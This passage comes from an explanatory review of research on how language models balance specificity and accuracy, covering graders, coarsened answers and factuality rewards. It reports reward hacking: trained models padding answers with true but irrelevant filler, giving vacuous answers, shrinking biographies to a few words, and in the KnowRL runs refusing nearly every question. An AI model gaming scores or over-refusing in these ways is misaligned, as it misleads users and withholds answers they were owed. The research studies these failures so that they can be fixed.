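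An error here is anything the grader marks as wrong. Deng and colleagues had pictures with known categories and a fixed hierarchy, so there was little room for dispute. For text, a language model usually has to judge. In a hand check, the grader that Goren and colleagues used accepted about 9% of the false claims and rejected about 10% of the true ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates elsewhere, a measured error rate of 20% would mean a real one of about 13%. The method would then make fewer errors than promised, but it would have removed more detail than necessary.

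Jiang and colleagues used a grader with confusing instructions. In one example, the grader is supposed to reject "Malia" as an answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, because Sasha is missing. Under a later instruction, it should accept "Malia" when a question asks for two names that include hers. The guarantee holds whatever the grader decides, as long as it grades new answers the same way.

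Under the same instructions, an answer is never wrong for being too general. The grader should accept "something" if the right answer is "lion", and "somebody wrote it" if the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A system that replied "something" to every question could therefore meet almost any limit on its error rate. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* criticizes guarantees of this kind because they can count incomplete or misleading answers as correct.

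## Does the pursuit of accuracy empty answers of content?

Answering "something" to every question is the best strategy under any score that counts only truth. If a true claim earns one point and a false one earns nothing, a claim's expected score is its probability. Making a claim less specific can't lower its probability, so a claim that can't be false, such as "Mark Bils was born at some time or other", has the highest expected score.

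An answer can lose its content in several ways. A vacuous claim tells the asker nothing beyond the question, as when someone asks where a person was born and hears "on Earth". Other claims narrow the answer down, but too little to be useful. For example, "the author died in the twentieth century" is little help to a publisher who needs to know whether a novel is out of copyright. Filler, such as a paragraph about garden design in a biography of one garden designer, is true and may be quite specific, but it isn't what the asker wanted to know.

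Coarsening can produce claims that are vacuous or too weak to use. A model can also keep its accuracy high by adding filler claims, writing shorter answers, or refusing to answer. These are not coarsening, because they don't make a claim less specific, but a score that counts only truth can encourage them too.

### Coarsening that goes too far

The rewriter that Jiang and colleagues trained to make claims vaguer sometimes removed almost all of their content. When they asked for a version of "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" that it was confident in, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". It reduced the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals to the claim that the number is a positive integer. The rewrite about Díaz also isn't a proper coarsening, because 8 May isn't an unusual birthday.

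Some rewrites replaced a claim about a person with a claim about what is known. The original gave Tim Whitnall's birthday as 12 May 1954, and the rewriter wrote that "there is no available information" about his birthdate. This cautious-sounding claim is false if any reference work gives the date. Another original claim was that the Japanese film director Tadashi Imai died in 1999, when he actually died in 1991. The version for moderate confidence, "sometime between the 1960s and 2000", was true. For higher confidence, the rewriter wrote that the date was uncertain or not specifically known, which was false.

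In another case the rewriter changed the subject. The original claim was that the poet Zia Fatehabadi used the *radif*, a repeated phrase at the end of a line, in his ghazals. The new claim, that the *radif* is a traditional feature of classical Urdu poetry, is true but no longer about Fatehabadi, so it would be filler in his biography.

The same model without this training tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". Jiang and colleagues suspect that its answers were vaguer than necessary when they asked for low confidence, and still too specific when they asked for high confidence. It could therefore lose information without becoming reliable. They picked their examples by hand, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

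Ellinger and Groh found that a model's answers can be mostly accurate but carry little information. Reducing LFM2.5-1.2B's dates to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%, but these answers scored only 3.4 on a utility scale that penalizes errors, where 0 means never answering and 100 means giving the correct full date every time.

A correct century is worth 18 points, so being right 87% of the time earns about 16 points per question, and the errors subtract nearly 13, leaving about 3. Even if every century had been right, the score would have been only 18. The original dates scored −74, so replacing them with centuries prevented a lot of harm, but answering "I don't know" would have prevented almost as much. Without the penalty for errors, switching from dates to centuries raises the score only from 12 to about 16, while accuracy rises sixfold.

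### Losing to "an author"

Ellinger and Groh also compared their models with answers that require no knowledge. For each of four kinds of question, they wrote one answer that fits every case: a book "was written by an author", a person "was married to someone", a thing "is owned by an entity" and a musician "is represented by a record label". They counted these generic answers as correct. A correct answer beat a wrong one or an "I don't know", and the more specific answer won if both were correct.

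The table shows how the models did against the generic answers before and after Ellinger and Groh trained the models to match their level of detail to their confidence.

| Model | Won before training | Lost before training | Won after training | Lost after training | Tied after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 7% | 93% | 33% | 62% | 5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12% | 88% | 34% | 64% | 2% |
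| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 80% | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% | 75% | 32% | 64% | 4% |

The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, partly because the rule ranks "an author" above "I don't know" even though both are equally uninformative. Before training, Gemma declined to answer about half of the questions, which accounted for two thirds of its losses. Most of the other models' losses came from wrong answers, which is a better reason to prefer the generic ones.

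Ties, which are correct answers no more specific than "an author", are better evidence of whether training empties answers of content. No model had any ties before training, but afterward they made up 19% of Qwen's answers. Qwen's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% to 53%, but its wins (more specific correct answers) rose by only 13 points. More than half of its apparent improvement therefore came from uninformative answers. For the other three models, most of the gains came from informative answers such as "a French author" for Voltaire's *Henriade*.

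### What happens when developers reward factual answers

Developers can train a model by letting it write answers, scoring each one automatically, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. Models often learn to score well in ways the developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

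Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward was

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

Here T is the number of claims and F is the number that the search results support. The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. In it, B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

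They trained the model with different combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
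| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest share of supported claims, but its answers were the least popular. Chen and colleagues found that it added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that it lacked details about his work, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

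Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers shorter, perhaps because of the "+ 1" in the first term. It prevents division by zero, but it also means that a single true claim earns only 0.5, while ten earn 0.91. Amatya and colleagues point out that this favours longer answers even when λ is zero.

### Shorter answers and refusals

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. A long answer earned one point if every claim in it was supported and zero otherwise. It lost up to 0.2 points if it contained little information, and another 0.2 for formatting errors.

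That deduction is too small to make detail worthwhile in many cases. Suppose a model can give a bare answer that is 95% likely to be right, or a full one with 20 claims that are each 98% likely to be right. The bare answer earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 points on average. If errors are independent, the full answer has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of containing no errors, so it earns 0.67 on average. The bare answer therefore scores higher, even though 98% of the claims in the full one would be true. Real errors tend to cluster, so long answers are somewhat less risky than in this example.

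Wang and colleagues report that their models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. The table shows how this affected the answers of one model, Qwen3-4B. The figures are calculated from the average number of claims per answer and the share that were right.

| Questions | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
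| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the shorter answers were better, with more true claims and far fewer false ones. On LongFact, where about 90% of the claims were already right, the model dropped six true claims to remove two false ones. On the supplied texts, it dropped about three true claims for each false one removed. Whether shorter answers are worth the loss of true claims therefore depends heavily on how accurate the model was to begin with.

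The share of biographies without errors rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals were counted as error-free. Wang and colleagues checked by hand and found that the trained model refused about 30% of these requests, so refusals could explain roughly three quarters of the increase.

Refusals had an even larger effect in KnowRL, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce in October 2026. KnowRL gives two points for a correct answer, one for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so the model should refuse unless it is more than two thirds sure. In several of the reproduction runs, the model ended up refusing nearly every question.

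The version released by KnowRL's developers raised its score on 500 SimpleQA questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as they had reported. But that score excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Another method, FAITH, shortened the answers instead. One of its early stages trains the model on brief answers to factual questions, and after that stage the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3. FAITH then had the highest precision of any method on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model, but its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

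### How much filler comes from the training?

Amatya and colleagues also trained a model with the reward designed by Chen and colleagues. When they asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. When they asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, it gave facts about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. This run left out the relevance term, but that term could have changed the reward by at most 0.1.

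With the full reward, 36% of the biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. This was the lowest rate among the methods that gave long answers, and the highest was 46%, so the reward isn't responsible for all of the irrelevant claims. Models evidently produce filler without being trained to, since removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision by 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the model trained with this reward.

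The reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the original number of training steps, so longer training could have made the problem worse. Their results show that filler raises the reward, but Chen and colleagues' comparison of different rewards is better evidence that models learn to exploit this.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the five methods' rewards favoured length, format or brevity over factuality and relevance. When they trained the same model with each method, none substantially improved its factuality. Smaller training budgets may explain part of this.

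### Checking whether the question alone gives the answer

Yona and colleagues' test blanks out the name in the question and checks whether the answer still follows, which catches "born on Earth" and "a positive integer". Ellinger and Groh's generic answers suggest a way to automate this test. For each kind of question, a developer writes the best answer that requires no knowledge, then gives no credit to any answer that is no more informative. Under this rule, the trained Qwen would have scored 33% instead of 53%.

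Someone has to write a generic answer for each kind of question, which is easy for "Who is the author of [X]?" but harder for ordinary conversation. The test also catches only completely vacuous claims. "A French author" passes, as it should, but so does "died in the twentieth century", even if the asker can't use it. Filler, such as facts about immigration law in an answer to "Who is [X]?", also passes because nobody could infer it from the question.

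### Filtering out trivial claims

*Core*, the 2024 method that gives little weight to claims one would expect to be true of anybody, is better suited to long answers. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose which claims to check when they tested their rewriters on biographies, because trivial claims can inflate the usual score.

This filter can miss some filler. A measure based on surprise could give a high weight to a mention of a temple in Henan Province in an answer about a humorist, because that is harder to predict than the claim that he is a person. Leaving trivial claims out of a score also doesn't remove them from the answer, so readers still have to read them.

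### Weighting claims by their information

An information-weighted score removes the reward for retreating to the least specific answer, since a vacuous claim earns no credit. It showed that LFM's century-level answers had little value, although accuracy alone made them look like a great success. This is probably the most useful remedy for a single question with a known type of answer, provided that the score penalizes errors.

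Long answers are harder to score for information, because a model can raise the total by adding claims. Chen and colleagues' detail term is a crude information score that counts every supported claim equally, and adding it to the reward for precision made the answers less helpful. Giving specific claims more weight wouldn't solve this, because specific claims can also be filler, such as the name of a famous garden designer in a biography of someone else.

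Designers of a score also have to decide how to treat answers that contain no claims. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues counted such answers as zero and 78% when they excluded those answers.

### Requiring a minimum level of detail

A system could replace any claim below a minimum level of detail with "I don't know", much as people do when an answer would be too vague to be worth giving. Ellinger and Groh's instructions for judging correctness explicitly rule out such a minimum. This makes sense for checking only whether an answer is true, but it lets a model score well with very broad answers.

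One way to build in a minimum would be to charge a small fixed cost for every claim, because it takes up the reader's time. With Ellinger and Groh's scores for dates and a cost of 0.2, a claim with probability p and information G is worth stating only if

pG − (1 − p) > 0.2

A speaker would then need to be 60% sure of a full date to give it, 78% sure of a year and 88% sure of a decade. She would never give only the century, because it is worth just 0.18 even when she is sure of it. But the right cost depends on the question, and the century might be what police need to know about an unidentified skeleton.

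A minimum is safer if "I don't know" is still allowed. In Ackerman and Goldsmith's work, students who had to be informative and couldn't decline to answer often gave answers they doubted. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to keep answers long by rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This made answers longer but led to the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long questions.

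### Rewarding relevance

When Chen and colleagues added the relevance term to the reward for precision, the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, and precision fell by less than two percentage points. This is the clearest success among the remedies, although no human evaluators checked the results. The term also worked less well when the researchers increased the reward for detail. With λ at 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, nearly as much as the 0.1 an answer earns for being preferred.

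Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the relevance term in their much shorter training runs. Their hand check also showed that a model labels many relevant claims as filler, so a strict filter would remove a lot of useful information.

Wang and colleagues used a similar comparison, giving their model an extra point when a judge preferred its answer to the original model's for containing more information. Answers still got shorter. The number of claims hardly rose, and they suspect the judge favoured the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. Judging relevance wouldn't catch vacuous claims either, since "Bils was born on some date" is relevant to the question of when he was born.

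## Can a model learn to choose the level itself?

Most of the methods so far, including Selective Abstraction and DRAG, work on answers a model has already written. A model that chose the right level of detail as it wrote would need to write only one short answer per question.

### Asking for the right level

The easiest way to get a model to choose how specific to be is to ask it to. OpenAI (2025) does this for numbers in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells models to use round numbers and words like "about" when they are uncertain of a quantity, and to give a range where that suits the question. Under this rule, a model asked how many species of megafauna (large animals) died out in the last ice age should answer "over 100" or "100-150" rather than "127".

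The rule covers only quantities, not birthplaces or professions. The same part of the document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no separate place for a coarse right answer. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document "a north star", so it is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not of how they do behave.

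Ellinger and Groh tested a more general instruction on four models, asking them to answer at a level of detail they were confident in, to give a broader answer instead of guessing, and to say "I don't know" if they doubted even that. The three smaller models scored about the same on dates with or without this instruction, and one did worse on places. Only Gemma 4 31B, the largest, clearly benefited.

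### Turning agreement into training examples

They then trained the models to do it. The main training questions asked when and where prominent people were born and died. Each model got its own training set, built from its own answers:

1. The model answers each question 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program works out everything each answer implies. "14 March 1879" also implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. For places, the program looks up the region, country and continent in Wikidata.
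3. The most specific value shared by at least 16 of the 20 answers becomes the target.
4. If at least 16 answers contain a usable date or place but no value reaches 16, the target is "I don't know". If fewer than 16 are usable, the program drops the question.
5. Software rewrites the model's own answers to state the target value, keeping as much of their wording as possible, and the model trains on the results.

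Suppose 17 of a model's answers about Mark Bils give various days in 1958 and three give days in 1961. The target is then "1958", whereas DRAG would give a much vaguer claim because it has to fit every answer.

No step compares the target with the truth. The aim is to get a model to express what it already repeats reliably, and Ellinger and Groh cite evidence that training on unfamiliar facts can make models invent more facts. The targets therefore depend heavily on the model. LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model, had 89 full dates and 728 centuries as targets, while Gemma had 1,318 full dates and 53 centuries. The target was "I don't know" for 748 of LFM's questions and 105 of Gemma's.

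A program can't easily find what 20 answers to a question such as "Who founded [X]?" share, because it can't use a calendar or map to compare them. For these questions, Ellinger and Groh used a recognition test on ladders from GRANOLA QA. At each level of a ladder, the model has to assign the right answer a higher probability than each of 20 wrong ones of the same kind, under three phrasings of the question. The test starts at the coarsest level and moves to finer levels until the model fails, and the last level it passed becomes the target. If the model fails at the coarsest level, they leave the question out. This produced only 69 to 85 training examples per model, about three quarters of them at the coarsest level.

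### Results on dates and places

The table gives each model's utility on people it had not trained on, from −100 (always wrong) to 100 (always right in full detail), with 0 for never answering. For the "best fixed level", Ellinger and Groh reduced all of a model's answers to the same level of detail, such as the year, and chose the level that scored highest on the test itself.

| Model and question | Untrained | Told to match detail to confidence | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
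|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −74 | −74 | −36 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −24 | −20 | −33 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 20 | 22 | 36 | 29 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −3 | 7 | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −34 | −33 | −35 | −8 | 10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12 | −25 | 17 | −4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −19 | −17 | 18 | −8 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19 | 33 | 20 | 19 | 17 |

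For the three smaller models, training matched or beat the best fixed level in all six comparisons, although only three of the differences were too large to attribute to chance (Ministral's on dates, and LFM's and Qwen's on places). This is a good result because the best fixed level was chosen with knowledge of the test. For Ministral, DRAG was clearly better than training on places and clearly worse on dates, while for Qwen there was no clear difference between the two methods. But DRAG needs 20 answers to every new question, while a trained model needs only one.

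The extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on single answers of its own, rewritten at the same level of detail, its score on dates fell from −74 to −76.

The scores don't show whether a model improved by coarsening its answers or by declining to answer. Ellinger and Groh also report the scores without the penalty for errors, and the difference between the two versions gives the share of wrong answers. From that, one can work out the rest:

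| Model and question | Right, before and after training | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% |
| Ministral, dates | 38% → 69% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Qwen, dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 19% | 0% → 10% |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |
| LFM, places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% |
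| Qwen, places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| Gemma, places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% |

Ministral improved on places by declining more questions, 62% in all, and it gave fewer right answers than before. Cutting answers to a fixed level can't make a model decline more often, so a model can score better against the best fixed level partly by declining more, without getting better at choosing a level.

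The evidence that the models really made their answers coarser is stronger for dates, where all four gave more right answers after training. The trained models differed in how specific their answers were. On the scale where a year scores 0.54 and a full date scores 1, right answers averaged 0.32 for LFM, 0.57 for Ministral and just over 0.8 for Qwen and Gemma. LFM mostly switched to decades and centuries, while Qwen and Gemma still gave many full dates.

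### Questions unlike the training examples

Ellinger and Groh also asked about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which appeared in the training examples. As in the test against generic answers, a right answer won, or the more specific one if both were right. "I don't know" beat a wrong answer. LFM's trained answer beat its original one on 46% of the questions and lost on 4%. The trained answer won on 32% and lost on 6% for Ministral, and won on 39% and lost on 12% for Qwen. Before training, Qwen said that the actor Paul Gross was married to Katharine Ross. After training, it said "a Canadian actress and producer", and his wife is the Canadian actress Martha Burns. Many of Qwen's new right answers were less informative, giving only "an author".

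A model that coarsened everything could also do well under this rule, so Ellinger and Groh tested whether the models coarsened the answers they were less confident in. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave, before this training, to the words of its own answer. For each type of question, they compared the least confident quarter of answers with the most confident quarter. They did this on these questions, on SimpleQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

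In all 12 combinations of model and question set, training made unconfident answers coarser more often than confident ones. A language model judged which answers had become coarser, and the odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for LFM on SimpleQA to 11.26 for Qwen on the unseen GRANOLA questions. If a model coarsens 20% of its confident answers (odds of one to four), an odds ratio of 1.31 means it coarsens about 25% of its unconfident ones, which is only slightly more. An odds ratio of 11.26 means it coarsens about 74% of them.

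The link remained after Ellinger and Groh controlled for the length and specificity of the original answers, though for some models on TruthfulQA it became weak enough that it could be due to chance. They trained each model only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

### Why Gemma did worse

Gemma was the exception. Cutting its dates to the year scored 30, compared with 16 after training, and the written instruction scored 33 on places, compared with 17 after training. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

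On the unseen kinds of question, the trained Gemma's answers won 14% of the comparisons and lost 47%. The proportion of right answers rose from 25% to 36%, but the proportion of wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%, because the model almost stopped saying "I don't know". In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons it lost, a wrong answer had replaced an "I don't know".

The training examples probably explain much of this, because Gemma may well have learned from them that every question has an answer. Its samples nearly always agreed on something about these famous people, so the answer was "I don't know" in only about 2% of its examples. It was never the answer in the recognition examples, because Ellinger and Groh left out the questions that a model failed completely.

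Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 16-out-of-20 rule also led Gemma to answer too often, but they didn't retrain it with a stricter one. On the questions they used for tuning, requiring all 20 samples to agree raised the average utility of Gemma's date targets from 26 to 36. The same requirement would have left only 9% of the place questions usable for LFM. A separate threshold for each model therefore seems worth trying.

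### Training a model to give more detail

Cohen and colleagues developed InFact to address the opposite problem, because they think models often give less specific answers than they could. For example, a model that could name Honolulu, or even the hospital, as Barack Obama's birthplace might answer only "the United States" because his name appears more often with the country in its training text.

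The training has two stages. In the first, the model answers a question and a program checks the answer against correct answers arranged in levels of specificity. If the answer is right but not the most specific, the training target is an answer from the next more specific level. If it is wrong, the target is "I don't know". In the second stage, the model learns to prefer answers with higher rewards. Right answers earn more the more specific they are, "I don't know" earns zero, and wrong answers earn −1.

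For Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the share of GRANOLA questions it got right at some level from 61% to 75%, and its informativeness score from 53 to 64. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the share it got right fell from 54% to 47%, but the share it got wrong fell from 47% to about 20%, because it declined to answer the rest. So training for more detail also made this model more cautious. Training also made some answers much longer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 mistakes by trained models and found that 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the models had learned to treat long answers as informative.

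The two aims are compatible. One method corrects answers that are too vague and the other corrects answers that are too precise, but both are meant to produce the most specific answer that a model can support. Although InFact's reward is designed to bring out detail, it often favours less specific answers. With the invented probabilities for Bils's birthday, the full date earns −0.80 on average, the year 0.26, the decade 0.44 and the century 0.45, so the reward would push this speaker towards the century, the vaguest of the four.

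The conflict is in InFact's first stage. If a model gives the wrong day in the right year, InFact trains it to answer "I don't know", which discards the correct year. If a model gives a correct but vague answer, InFact adds the missing detail whether or not the model had learned it, which could train the model to guess.

Ellinger and Groh's sampling can also miss details that a model has learned. If all 20 answers are "the United States", the target is "the United States", even if the model has also learned the city. Their recognition test could detect this by checking whether the model ranks Honolulu above 20 other cities. A combined method could then make an answer more specific when the model passes the test and less specific when its samples disagree. Passing is some evidence that the model could have produced the detail unaided, but not proof, as Ellinger and Groh point out.

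### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Training on agreement can't correct an error that all the samples share. Gemma's answer for when Harold Urey was born went from "29 January 1898" to "1898", which is vaguer but still wrong. Its answer for where Jomo Kenyatta died remained "Nairobi", which is also wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how common such mistakes are. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in all 15 random samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, disagreement between samples will reveal a shrinking share of their mistakes.

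Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect from the models' internal activity. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on that activity and measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it did so 92% of the time for errors that varied and 79% for self-consistent ones.

One cause may be that a real association can lead to a false answer. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, so a model may say he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated such errors from plain guesses by blocking the flow of information from the person's name inside the model. They classed an error as association-driven if the blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average right answer.

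They then tried to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on questions where it had plainly guessed, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. After training on questions where it had made association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of new ones, apparently because the model's activity during these errors looks much like its activity during ordinary recall. These errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. Training examples about famous people, such as Ellinger and Groh's, are therefore likely to include some of these errors.

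Coarsening would often fix these mistakes, but the model has no sign that it is needed, so the signal has to come from outside the model. A second model can help. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal activity to the detector improved its detection of self-consistent errors in every test Tan and colleagues ran.

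Developers could build training targets the same way, by drawing samples from two models. If one outputs "Nairobi" and the other "Mombasa", the most specific value they share is "Kenya". However, the target would also lose any correct detail that only one model produced. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources instead, which avoids that loss. A model that can look up where Kenyatta died may find Mombasa and not need a coarser answer.
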